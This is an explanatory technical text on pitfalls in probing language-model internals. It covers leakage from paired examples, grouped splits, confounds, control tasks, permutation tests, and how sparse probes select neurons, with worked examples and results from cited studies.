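Related items can raise or lower a score, depending on how their labels are related. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes both errors in an earlier version of the same work, which trained probes to predict which of two replies people preferred. One probe received the difference between the two replies' activations, and the dataset contained each difference twice, once with its sign and label reversed. The probe was built to give opposite answers to opposite inputs, so it got the reversed copy right whenever it had learned the original, and it scored 84.5%. Another probe judged single replies. For 74% of its test replies, the other reply to the same conversation was in the training set with the opposite label, and the probe scored 21.75%. It scored above chance when the split kept both replies in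 each pair together.

Such errors can also distort the choice of layer. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), each example came in two versions with opposite labels. At layer 8, a random split gave 24.4% accuracy, while keeping both versions on the same side of the split gave 56%. A researcher who compared layers on the random split would partly be choosing the layer where separating the pairs lowers accuracy least.

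The grouped split introduced earlier for topics fixes this by putting everything from one question, problem or pair on the same side. If each pair has one positive and one negative member, both sides also stay balanced. Cho and colleagues grouped their folds by question. Their main dataset, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions about common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers, so a random split would often have put two answers to the same question on opposite sides.

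How much grouping changes a result varies widely:

- In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a difference between two kinds of reasoning trace fell from 0.085 to 0.037 when all traces of one problem stayed together.
- In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), 37% of the positive test words had a variant in the training set, such as the same word with a capital letter. Grouping the variants lowered the median balanced accuracy from 87.4% to 84.1%.
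- *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) probed neighbouring positions in long sequences, where the quantity of interest changes slowly. The median share of variance that the probe explained was 98.6% with random positions and 97.6% when training and testing used different sequences.
- In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), grouping changed AUROC by at most 0.003 in five models.

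The last result comes from probes with nearly perfect scores, which leakage could raise only slightly. A random split alone can't show whether leakage has inflated a score, so researchers have to run the grouped split.

### Testing on another dataset

Grouping makes the test fair for new questions from the same dataset. A different dataset is a harder test, and the spread over splits does not show how well a probe will do on it. Cho and colleagues repeated their experiments with three seeds, which changed the splits and the folds. Within TruthfulQA, the standard deviation of AUROC over seeds was at most 0.002 for the six models where they report it. When they trained on TruthfulQA and tested on other datasets, the standard deviation reached about 0.20 for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B.

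A standard deviation from three seeds is very rough, but a hundredfold difference needs an explanation. Cho and colleagues suggest a mismatch between dataset and model. Another possible explanation is that many directions separate the answers in TruthfulQA almost equally well, so training with a new seed gives a slightly different direction, and these directions score very differently on other datasets.

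A probe with a small spread can also fail on a different dataset. For Qwen2-7B, a probe trained on TruthfulQA was consistently worse than chance on HaluEval, a dataset of hallucinated answers, with an AUROC of 0.237 and a standard deviation of only 0.003. A probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.984, so the information was present but in a different direction. Training on several datasets together raised the average AUROC on three datasets that the probe had not seen from 0.660 to 0.905 for Qwen2-7B and from 0.394 to 0.806 for Mistral-7B. The three small GPT-2 models gained at most 0.052.

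### Labels that coincide with something else

Probes often fail on a new dataset because of a confound, a property that correlates with the label in the training data but is not the one of interest. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) gives the example of language learners' essays, where pupils at one level sit the same exam and write on the same topic. A probe for proficiency can therefore succeed by recognising topics. Holding out a whole corpus for testing lowers the score of a probe that relies on topic, but doesn't prevent the probe from learning to rely on it.

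In the extreme case, the confound and the label are identical. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, probed Qwen3-14B for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (choosing the best explanation). Each type's 250 tasks all came from one benchmark, and no two types shared a benchmark. At layer 32, the probe reached 100% accuracy in five-fold cross-validation. A probe for the benchmark a task came from necessarily reached 100% too, because the two sets of labels are the same.

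Sahoo and colleagues then removed task format from the activations by regressing each dimension on the benchmark, the number of answer options and response length, and subtracting the prediction. A probe on the residuals scored about 33.5%, against 33.3% for chance. They conclude that the original probe had detected task format and not reasoning.

The 100% accuracy is not evidence that the model represents types of reasoning, but the fall to chance doesn't show that it fails to represent them. The method made that fall almost inevitable. A regression on the benchmark predicts roughly the mean activation of each benchmark's tasks, so subtracting its predictions leaves all three classes with nearly the same mean. At zero weights, the slope of a logistic regression's loss depends only on the differences between the class means. If there are no differences, zero weights are already optimal and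 the probe can only guess. This would happen even if the model did represent reasoning types. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may remove real signal, and they leave a regression on only option count and length to future work.

Their other checks are less conclusive than they could be. The probe remained nearly perfect when they used only the two four-option benchmarks, so the number of options can't fully explain its accuracy. They also report that the number of options alone predicts the reasoning type with 33.3% accuracy. It should allow 66.7%, because only the abductive tasks have two options, and a guess between the other two types is right half the time. A dataset in which every type of reasoning appears in every format would settle the question.

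When wording is the suspected confound, a probe can be compared directly with a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only which words a text contains. *PRISM* (2026) audited a probe, published by Abdelnabi and Salem in 2025, that recognised with 95.1% accuracy whether a model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested. A bag-of-words classifier reached 96.5% on the same sentences, mostly from words such as "test" and "hypothetical". The split also had leaks, as 676 of the 1,370 test examples had their partner in the training set. After *PRISM* removed these and some duplicates, the word classifier still scored 96.0%, so the leaks don't explain its success.

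*Structured but Silent* (2026) instead uses 220 queries written so that their wording points to the wrong answer. Its probes predict which capabilities a query requires, and their accuracy fell from 94.0% on ordinary queries to 60.5% on these. The accuracy of three text-only classifiers fell from 83–86% to 36–39%. The wording therefore accounts for at most part of the probes' original accuracy, although the misleading queries may also be harder for other reasons.

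### Control tasks

A probe may also score highly because it has memorised its inputs. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a baseline for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed the language model ELMo for the part of speech of each word in a sentence. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

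| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are equally accurate, but the one with a hidden layer can memorise nearly everything, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse the ranking of two layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer.

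Low selectivity doesn't show whether the probe or the network is responsible, because random labels for words become easier for any probe to learn if the network represents words clearly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after its own probe scored 74.5% on a control task. That score would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, which contradicted the paper's other evidence.

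A control task needs inputs that recur. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can do better than chance on such a task only for words that also occur in the training set. In the running example each text occurs once, so giving each text a random label would be the same as shuffling the labels. If the texts share topics, the researcher can give each topic a random label instead. A high score on these labels under a random split would mean that the probe can recognise topics and may have used them to predict the real labels. If whole topics were held out, no probe could beat chance on the random labels, because the test topics would not appear in the training set. This is also why a grouped split prevents leakage.

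### Shuffled labels

The permutation test introduced earlier, which reruns the procedure on shuffled labels, addresses a different doubt: whether the procedure could have scored as well with labels that have no connection to the activations. (Some papers blur the distinction: *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) calls its shuffled labels a control task.) If k of N shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, then

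p = (k + 1)/(N + 1)

In the report on the running example, the highest of 200 shuffled scores was 56.3%, far below 85.0%, so p is 1/201, or 0.005.

A permutation test has to repeat every step that used the real labels, including the choice of layer, on the shuffled labels. Suppose that none of 32 layers carries any information and that their errors are independent. The best layer would still score 59.4% on average on 120 test texts. If the researcher picks that layer first and then shuffles the labels for that layer only, the shuffled scores will centre on 50%, and the test will give a false positive at the 5% level about four times in five. If each shuffled run also picks its own best layer, the shuffled scores will centre on 59.4% too, and the false positive rate will return to 5%.

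Published work often reruns only part of the procedure. *Learning to Read Out* compared its results under the grouped split with shuffled baselines from the ungrouped one, so the same categories of words might not pass with matching baselines. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) refitted its probes on control labels in every fold but kept the penalty that had suited the real labels. This gives the real probe a small advantage, though it probably matters little for a single penalty.

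Labels also have to be shuffled by group, as in splits and the bootstrap. If all the texts on a topic have the same label, the researcher should shuffle the labels of whole topics, because shuffling the labels of individual texts makes the shuffled scores vary too little.

Even a correct permutation test can't detect leakage or a confound. Shuffling assigns unrelated labels to near-copies of a text, so a leak that raises the real score leaves the shuffled scores near chance. Sahoo and colleagues' probe passed a test with 5,000 shuffles (p < 0.0002) because the benchmarks linked its labels to the activations.

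Shuffling labels only within each level of a known confound tests whether a probe has learned anything beyond that confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into another run of the model would succeed. Early positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. The paper therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate. All 50 probes at its main layers beat this baseline, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they had learned more than position. Shuffling labels within each of the three reasoning benchmarks would change nothing, because every task in a benchmark has the same label, so every shuffled run would equal the real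 one and p would be 1.

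## How does a sparse probe choose its neurons?

The checks described so far test a probe's score. A sparse probe also gives a list of neurons with non-zero weight. This list depends partly on the penalty, the units of the activations, the number of texts and the selection algorithm, so the neurons on it are not necessarily the ones that carry the information. From here on, suppose that the 4,096 columns of the running example are neurons.

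### When a neuron gets a weight

An L1 probe minimises the average logistic loss on the n training texts plus the penalty λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

Let rᵢ be the probe's error on training text i, which is the label (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. For each neuron j, define

gⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢⱼrᵢ

This is the covariance between the neuron's activation and the errors, because the constant b makes the errors add up to zero. If neuron j has no weight yet, giving it a tiny weight of size ε with the right sign lowers the average loss by about ε|gⱼ| and raises the penalty by ελ. The neuron therefore gets a weight only if |gⱼ| exceeds λ. In the finished fit, |gⱼ| is exactly λ for every selected neuron and at most λ for every other one.

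An L2 penalty has no such threshold. For any neuron with a non-zero gⱼ, a tiny weight ε reduces the loss by more than the (λ/2)ε² it adds to the penalty, so practically all 4,096 neurons get some weight.

When λ is very large, all of an L1 probe's weights are zero and it gives every text the same probability. With 240 positive and 240 negative training texts, gⱼ is then a quarter of the difference between the neuron's mean activation on positives and on negatives. As λ falls, the neuron with the largest difference enters first. Its weight changes the probe's errors, which changes gⱼ for all the other neurons, and the next neuron enters when its |gⱼ| reaches λ. A neuron can later drop out if its weight returns to zero.

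### How the penalty and the units affect the count

Suppose that the neurons all have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to the labels. Before any neuron has a weight, each gⱼ has a standard deviation of 0.5/√480, or 0.023. About 117 of the 4,096 neurons would exceed a penalty of 0.05 by chance and about 9 would exceed 0.07, but probably none would exceed 0.10. The final number of selected neurons differs somewhat, because each neuron that enters changes the errors.

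Choosing λ for the best validation accuracy doesn't give the right number of neurons either. *Sparse Classification* (Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys, 2017) simulated data in which 30 of 1,000 inputs determined the label. It compared L1 with an exact search for the best classifier with at most k inputs, choosing both λ and k on validation data. As the number of examples grew, the exact search soon selected about 30 inputs, but L1 still selected many more. This is probably because the L1 penalty also shrinks the weights of the useful inputs. A smaller λ shrinks them less, which improves predictions, but it also lets in useless inputs.

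The same paper includes a real dataset of 14,858 gene measurements from 1,145 lung cancer patients. To distinguish two types of tumour, L1 logistic regression used 171 genes and reached an AUROC of 0.987, while the exact search used 50 genes and reached 0.982. With a different loss function, the exact search used only 30 genes and reached 0.975. The number of genes selected therefore varied almost sixfold with little change in AUROC.

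Units matter because multiplying a neuron's activations by ten also multiplies gⱼ by ten. Before the probe has any weights, a neuron with an activation of 1 on five positive texts and 0 on all the others has a gⱼ of 0.005. A neuron with a standard deviation of 1 and class means 0.1 apart has a gⱼ of 0.025, so it enters first. Rescaling both neurons to a standard deviation of 1, as is common, raises the first neuron's gⱼ to 0.051 and leaves the second's unchanged, which reverses the order. Neither choice is wrong, but a researcher who reports a list of neurons should say whether the activations were rescaled.

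### No more neurons than texts

An L1 probe generally can't select more neurons than it has training texts. The statistician Hui Zou lists this among the limitations of L1 in a talk about selecting genes, where samples are also scarce. Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, proves it for squared error, logistic loss and many other losses, provided that the inputs have a continuous distribution. (The lasso is linear regression with an L1 penalty.)

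The proof uses the condition that |gⱼ| equals λ for every selected neuron. A neuron's activations on 480 texts form a vector with 480 entries, so among any 481 neurons, at least one vector is a linear combination of the others, say x₁ = Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ. The same combination holds for the neurons' covariances with the errors, so g₁ = Σⱼ cⱼgⱼ. If the probe had selected all 481 neurons, each of these covariances would be +λ or −λ. Dividing by λ, the coefficients cⱼ, with plus or minus signs, would have to add up to exactly 1 or −1, which has probability zero for continuous data.

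The running example can therefore never yield more than 480 neurons, or 12% of the 4,096, even if 2,000 of them carry the signal. If a probe reads every layer at once, the percentage is smaller and looks more impressive. In a model with 34 layers of 10,240 neurons, 480 neurons are 0.14% of the total of 348,160. The claim that "fewer than 0.2% of neurons are enough" would then follow from the size of the training set, whatever the network was like.

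Tibshirani also proves that the L1 solution is unique for continuous inputs, but activations don't always meet that condition. If two neurons are active only on the same single training text, their rescaled activations are identical, and L1 can divide the weight between them in any proportion. Tibshirani gives an example with 5 observations and 10 inputs in which two algorithms were run on the same data with the same penalty, and one selected three inputs while the other selected four.

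### Two neurons with the same signal

Even a unique solution can change completely with a new sample. Suppose neurons A and B have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, and each has a true correlation of 0.5 with the label. With squared error in place of logistic loss, one can work out the weights by hand. The objective is

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

with the label and the neurons rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that A's correlation with the label in this sample is 0.505 and B's is 0.495. With 480 texts, the gap between the two has a standard deviation of about 0.012, so a gap of 0.010 is entirely ordinary.

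Set λ to 0.4. Neuron A enters first, with a weight of 0.505 − 0.4 = 0.105. That leaves B with a covariance with the errors of

0.495 − 0.95 × 0.105 = 0.395

which is below 0.4, so B gets nothing. It would enter only if λ fell to 0.305. In a second sample with the two correlations swapped, L1 would select B and drop A.

Zou and Hastie (2005) proposed the elastic net in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. It adds an L2 penalty to the L1 penalty. They say that it tends to include or exclude strongly correlated inputs together. The table compares the three penalties, with an L2 penalty of (0.4/2) Σⱼ wⱼ² in the last two rows.

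| Penalty | Sample 1: A | Sample 1: B | Sample 2: A | Sample 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.105 | 0 | 0 | 0.105 |
| L2 | 0.224 | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.224 |
| Elastic net | 0.054 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.054 |

In this example, the elastic net keeps both neurons whenever the L2 coefficient is above 0.05. The sample still affects the weights, which swap, but the list of selected neurons stays the same.

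The switch does not show up in the L1 probe's accuracy, because A and B predict the label equally well on new texts. B gets a zero weight because it adds too little to A in this sample to offset the penalty, not because it carries no information. The abstract of *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* calls L1 alone "not a very satisfactory variable selection method" when inputs far outnumber examples.

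### When L1 finds the right neurons

There are conditions under which L1 does recover the right set. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, studied data in which the answer is a weighted sum of k out of p inputs plus random noise. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, L1 finds exactly those k with a probability that approaches 1 for large problems, provided that the number of examples exceeds

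2k log(p − k) + k + 1

by some fixed proportion. Well below this number, the probability approaches 0. The result also requires a suitable λ and true weights that are not too small.

The logarithm keeps this number low. For 10 neurons among 348,160, the main term is 255 and the total is 266. For 10 among 4,096, the total is 177. With 480 training texts, L1 could recover up to 27 neurons among 4,096, or 18 among 348,160, so searching 85 times as many neurons reduces the number it could recover by only a third.

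Real activations are much less favourable. Wainwright's formula is also for a continuous answer, and a yes-or-no label carries less information. Bertsimas and colleagues similarly prove that classification by exact search needs at most a constant times (2 + σ²)k log(p − k) examples, where σ² is the noise variance. They don't give the constant's value, so we can't use the result to determine whether 480 texts are enough.

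Correlated neurons are a greater obstacle. L1 also requires what statisticians often call the irrepresentable condition, which Wainwright treats as a form of mutual incoherence. For every neuron outside the true set, a linear regression that predicts its activation from the true neurons must have coefficients whose absolute values sum to less than 1.

As an example that breaks the condition, suppose the answer is exactly A + B, where A and B are independent neurons with a standard deviation of 1. Neuron C, also with a standard deviation of 1, has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them but adds nothing to the answer. Regressing C on A and B gives coefficients of 0.6 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2. The covariance with the answer is 1 for A, 1 for B and 1.2 for C, so C enters first, when the penalty λ falls to 1.2. A and B join at 0.7. Below 0.7, C keeps a weight of about 0.71λ, which reaches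 zero only when the penalty does. The example has no noise or sampling error, so more data would not help.

If A alone determined the answer and B had a correlation of 0.95 with A, the condition would only just hold. For correlated inputs that meet the condition, Wainwright proves that some multiple of 2k log(p − k) examples is enough, but the multiple may be large.

All these results also assume that there is a true set to recover. That holds in a simulation, where the researcher decides which inputs produce the label. In a probing study, the text determines both the label and the activations, and many neurons may respond to the same property. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* that different sets of neurons can represent one concept, with no single correct set. If A and B carry the same signal, a theorem about recovering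 the right neuron does not apply, because neither is the only right one.

### Choosing exactly k neurons

Gurnee and colleagues fix the number of neurons, k, in advance instead of adjusting a penalty until few remain. They then look for the best set of k neurons. There are about 4 × 10²⁹ ways to choose ten neurons from 4,096, too many to test, so they use shortcuts.

The simplest method ranks neurons by mean difference. It subtracts each neuron's mean activation on negatives from its mean on positives, then keeps the k neurons with the largest differences. With balanced classes, this is the order in which L1 would favour neurons before any has a weight. Because the method scores each neuron separately, it would keep both A and B from the earlier example even if B added almost nothing.

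Adaptive thresholding takes account of how neurons work together. It starts with many neurons and removes them in stages:

1. Fit a logistic regression with an elastic-net penalty on the current neurons.
2. Keep those with the largest absolute weights, up to the next size on a schedule.
3. Fit again on the neurons that remain, and repeat.

In the study of model size, one such run goes from 256 neurons down to one and produces a probe at each size along the way.

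Optimal sparse probing searches for the best set of neurons and a proof that no other set is better. It fits a support vector machine, a linear classifier with a different loss, under the constraint that at most k weights are non-zero. The search uses cutting planes, a method that Bertsimas and colleagues describe in detail. It represents each set of neurons as a list of zeros and ones, and the lowest penalised loss that a classifier can reach with that set is a function of the list. This function is also defined for values between 0 and 1 and is convex, so its tangent at any one set gives a lower bound on the loss of every other set. The algorithm computes the loss and the tangent for a starting set, picks the set with the smallest lower bound, adds the tangent for that set, and repeats. When the smallest lower bound equals the loss of a set it has already tried, no other set can have a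 lower loss.

After any of these methods, Gurnee and colleagues refit a logistic regression on the selected neurons only. This undoes the shrinkage from the selection step. In the two-neuron example, refitting on A without a penalty would raise its weight from 0.105 to 0.505.

They compared several methods by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of texts or tokens the probe labels positive that really are positive) and recall (the share of real positives that the probe finds). The table averages scores over many features and models, using the best layer for each, so all the scores are probably a little high. Mutual information measures how much knowing a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. The method in the L1 row ranks neurons by their absolute weights in an L1 probe.

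| Selection method | F1 with 1 neuron | F1 with 8 neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The F-statistic compares the difference between the class means with the spread within each class, so the scale of a neuron's activations doesn't affect it. Choosing neurons by F-statistic gave the same accuracy as choosing them by the plain mean difference, which suggests that scale mattered little in these experiments. With eight neurons, the two methods that evaluate neurons jointly did slightly better than the three that score them one at a time.

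Ranking methods with similar scores can choose different neurons. Fan and colleagues applied six ranking methods to the same BERT activations and compared the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons. Each method's average Jaccard similarity with the others was between 0.09 and 0.27, although the methods that agreed most shared more than 60% of their top neurons.

### What a proof of optimality covers

When a sparse probe whose neurons were chosen by a ranking method does badly, one can't tell whether no small set would work or the ranking missed a good one. A completed proof that the chosen set is optimal removes that doubt for the training data. If the best eight neurons have a high loss, so does every other set of eight.

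The guarantee covers only neurons that pass an initial filter. To make the search fast enough, Gurnee and colleagues considered only the 50 neurons in a layer with the largest differences in mean activation between the classes, which leaves 537 million possible sets of eight. In the largest model they studied, a layer has 16,384 neurons. The filter can discard a neuron that is useful only in combination with others. For example, suppose one neuron's activation is signal plus noise and another's is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, but the second has the same mean in both classes, so it would not pass the filter.

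They also stopped each search after 60 seconds. Many searches reached that limit, especially for larger k, and returned a set without a proof that it was optimal. Where the proof was complete, it held for one strength of the L2 penalty, which they often had to set fairly high for speed. These limits, and the difference between training loss and test score, help explain how a simple ranking by L1 weights could score slightly higher with eight neurons.

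A proof of optimality applies only to the sample that was searched. In the earlier example with k = 1, an exact search would choose A in the first sample and B in the second, and each choice would be provably optimal for its sample. The proof also doesn't show how much worse the runner-up is, so in the first sample B might be worse than A by a thousandth of the loss or by half of it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse probe may leave out important neurons that are redundant in the dataset, and suggest removing the selected neurons and searching again to find the rest.

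Small samples make the search slower and its result less reliable. In simulations by Bertsimas and colleagues with 1,000 inputs, searches on few examples ran into a three-minute limit, while those on many examples finished in seconds. With too few examples, the optimal set also differed from the true one. The search had usually found its best set early and spent most of its time proving that the set was optimal. A researcher with little data may therefore wait longest for this proof, even though the optimal set is then less likely to be the true one.

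### Ranking by elastic-net weights

In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) rank neurons by their weights in an elastic-net probe, which lets correlated neurons share weight instead of excluding one another. The paper uses "neuron" for any dimension of a representation, including the output of a whole transformer layer. The probes assign each word one of many labels, such as noun or verb, with separate weights for each label. For each label, the researchers select the neurons with the largest absolute weights until these make up a small share of the label's total absolute weight. They then pool the neurons from all labels and raise the share until the pool reaches the size they want.

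The ranking depends on the two penalties, λ₁ for L1 and λ₂ for L2. Durrani and colleagues try a grid of pairs and choose the one with the highest value of

0.5(A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5(A_none − A_all)

A_top and A_bottom are the probe's accuracies using only its top or bottom 20% of neurons, with the others set to zero. A_all is its accuracy with all neurons, and A_none is the accuracy of a probe trained without penalties. The second bracket discourages penalties so strong that they damage the probe. The first favours penalties that concentrate the useful weights in few neurons, so the procedure is biased towards a concentrated answer.

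One method finds a minimal set by retraining the probe on the top neurons and adding more until its accuracy comes within a chosen tolerance of the full probe's. For parts of speech in BERT, a tolerance of 0.5 points gave 400 of 9,984 neurons, and 2 points gave 250. For the harder task of assigning detailed grammatical categories, the same change in tolerance reduced the count from 1,500 to 698.

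With 120 test texts, such tolerances would be too small to be meaningful. Each text is worth 0.83 points, so a tolerance of 0.5 points would require the smaller probe to get at least as many texts right as the full one, and a tolerance of 2 points would allow it two more mistakes. In the earlier comparison of two layers, the difference between the probes had a standard error of 3.3 points. With an error that large, the size of the minimal set would depend heavily on which texts were in the test set.

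## If a few neurons are enough, is the information concentrated in them?

Suppose a probe on ten of the 4,096 neurons in the running example reaches 85% accuracy, the same as a probe on all of them. A paper might then report that ten neurons encode the property. That claim can mean four different things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency: the ten neurons are enough to predict the label | Score a probe on the ten, using held-out texts |
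| Uniqueness: no ten of the other neurons would do as well | Score probes on random sets of ten, then search the other 4,086 for the best ten |
| Necessity: no probe can predict the label without the ten | Remove the ten and refit a probe on the other 4,086 |
| Use: the model itself relies on the ten | Change their activations while the model runs and measure its output |

A sparse probe tests only sufficiency. If two neurons carry the same signal, each is sufficient to predict the label and neither is necessary. Necessity implies uniqueness, because if the other 4,086 neurons together can't predict the label, no ten of them can. But uniqueness doesn't imply necessity, because ten strong neurons may beat any other ten even though thousands of weak ones together predict the label just as well. Tests of sufficiency, necessity and uniqueness don't involve the model's output, so they can't show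 that the model uses the neurons.

### Accuracy against the number of neurons

Many papers plot a sparse probe's accuracy against its number of neurons, k. If the curve rises steeply and then levels off, it is tempting to conclude that a few neurons hold the information. Three imaginary networks, each with 4,096 neurons, show why the curve isn't enough:

- Single: one neuron predicts the label with 85% accuracy and the others carry nothing.
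- Copied: 400 neurons are exact copies of that neuron and the others carry nothing.
- Spread: every neuron carries a weak signal, with class means 0.2 standard deviations apart and noise that is independent of the other neurons' noise.

In the spread network, averaging k neurons leaves the distance between the class means at 0.2 but divides the noise by √k. The accuracy is therefore Φ(0.1√k), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The table gives average accuracies for probes with the best possible weights.

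| Neurons | Single: selected | Single: random | Copied: selected | Copied: random | Spread: selected or random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 50.0% | 85% | 53.4% | 54.0% |
| 10 | 85% | 50.1% | 85% | 72.5% | 62.4% |
| 100 | 85% | 50.9% | 85% | 85.0% | 84.1% |

The selected neurons give the same curve in the single and copied networks, and only the curve for random sets differs, so a report should plot both curves. The gap between the curves at small k shows how much the selection helps, and the point where the random curve reaches the selected one shows how widely the signal is spread across the network.

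A selected set of neurons can outperform random sets without being the only set that performs that well. In the copied network, a selected neuron outperforms 90% of randomly chosen ones, but 399 others are exactly as good. To find those, the researcher has to remove the selected neurons and search again, as Gurnee and colleagues recommend for redundant neurons.

In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) ran the random-set comparison on three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their probes read neurons at the last token of the prompt and predicted whether the model would give a false answer. To score each neuron, they took the average difference in a measure of its activity between true and false answers and multiplied it by the size of the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream. On CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts, they first selected as many neurons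 as the residual stream has dimensions. The table shows the AUROC.

| Neurons | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random, mean of 50 draws | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Lowest scores | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

The score identifies neurons that are useless for this task, since probes on the lowest-ranked ones perform close to chance. But with thousands of neurons, a random set did slightly better than the top-ranked set. Derogar Odolou and colleagues suggest that many highly ranked neurons in later layers carry overlapping information, which would explain this result. A ranking that scores neurons one at a time can't avoid this overlap.

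Selecting neurons helped more when the sets were small. Derogar Odolou and colleagues kept the neuron ranking from CounterFact, trained new probes on two other question sets, and compared selected sets of 4 to 256 top-ranked neurons with 250 random sets of the same size. Each random set matched the selected set's number of neurons in every layer, so choosing a better layer couldn't explain an advantage. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the selected neurons beat the random average for every model and size, with the largest margins at the smallest sizes. On TruthfulQA, they beat it only up to 64 neurons for Mistral and 128 for Llama, and never for Qwen. The paper also cites a 2026 study of medical language models by Vankadaru and colleagues, in which a few hundred random neurons recovered much of the signal. Derogar Odolou and colleagues conclude that their selected neurons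 are an efficient way to build a small probe, but not the only neurons that carry the information.

The shape of the curve also depends on the amount of training data. With 480 texts, adding weakly informative neurons can lower test accuracy, because the probe has more weights to fit and little added information. A peak at a small k may therefore reflect the size of the dataset. On TriviaQA, the best curves for selected neurons peaked at 256 or 512 neurons.

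The classifier also affects the curve. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) tested this in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, using grammatical properties such as tense and gender, mainly in a multilingual version of BERT. Their "neurons" are the 768 dimensions of the model's word representations. For 156 combinations of language, property and layer, they combined two classifiers with three ways of ranking the dimensions, and also tried each ranking in reverse and a random order.

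In almost half of these cases, the top-ranked dimensions did better than random ones, which did better than the bottom-ranked. In the others, one classifier did better with random or bottom-ranked dimensions than the other did with its own top-ranked ones. Someone comparing two papers' curves could therefore prefer the worse ranking because it came with the better classifier. One of the classifiers was also more prone to memorising the labels of individual words, which raises its accuracy whichever dimensions it receives. To compare rankings fairly, a researcher should train the same type of classifier on every set of neurons.

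### Removing the sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte of text in more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network had a memory of 4,096 units, which it updated after each byte. They then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to predict whether a review was positive from the memory at the end of the review. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, this probe used surprisingly few units, and one of them was highly predictive by itself.

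On the IMDB dataset of film reviews, a threshold on that unit gave 92.30% accuracy, and a probe on all 4,096 units gave 92.88%. Radford and colleagues took this small gap to suggest that the unit represented almost all the information about sentiment that the network retained. But the gap would be just as small if many other units carried the same information, as in the copied network, so it doesn't show that the unit was necessary. The small number of units in the L1 probe also doesn't show that the others were uninformative.

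Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed the unit and refitted the probe on the other 4,095 units. They used four datasets: IMDB, two sets of short film reviews (SST and MR) and one set of customer reviews (CR).

| Dataset | All units | Without the sentiment unit | Sentiment unit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| MR | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
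| CR | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

On every dataset, using the other units gave higher accuracy than using the sentiment unit alone. Removing the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points. Each dataset had only one split, so differences of half a point are uncertain, but accuracy would have fallen to about 50% if the information had been only in that unit.

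This test requires refitting the probe. In the earlier example of two neurons with nearly the same signal, the L1 probe gave all its weight to A. If a researcher sets A to zero without refitting, the probe's accuracy falls to chance. After refitting, the probe uses B and recovers almost all its accuracy. Even with refitting, a small dataset can make neurons look more necessary than they are, because 480 texts may be enough to find ten strong neurons but too few to learn good weights for thousands of weak ones.

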